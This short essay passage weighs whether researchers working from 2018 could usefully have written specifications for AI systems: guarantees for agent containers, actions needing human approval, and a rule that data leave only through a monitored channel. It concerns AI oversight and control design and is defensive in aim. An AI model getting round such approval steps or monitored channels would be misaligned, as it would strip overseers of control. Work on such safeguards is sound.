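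Specifications for AI systems themselves were the work that others were least likely to do. These might state what a container for AI agents must guarantee, which actions need a person's approval, and what that person has to see before deciding. If a few researchers had worked on these questions from 2018, today's provers would have more to prove. But the researchers would have had to guess what the systems would be like. In 2018 there were no language-model agents that could use a computer, so a detailed specification would probably have described some other kind of machine. A simple requirement, such as that no data may leave except through a monitored channel, would still apply, but it is short enough to write today. The early work would have been useful only if it had produced something better than that.
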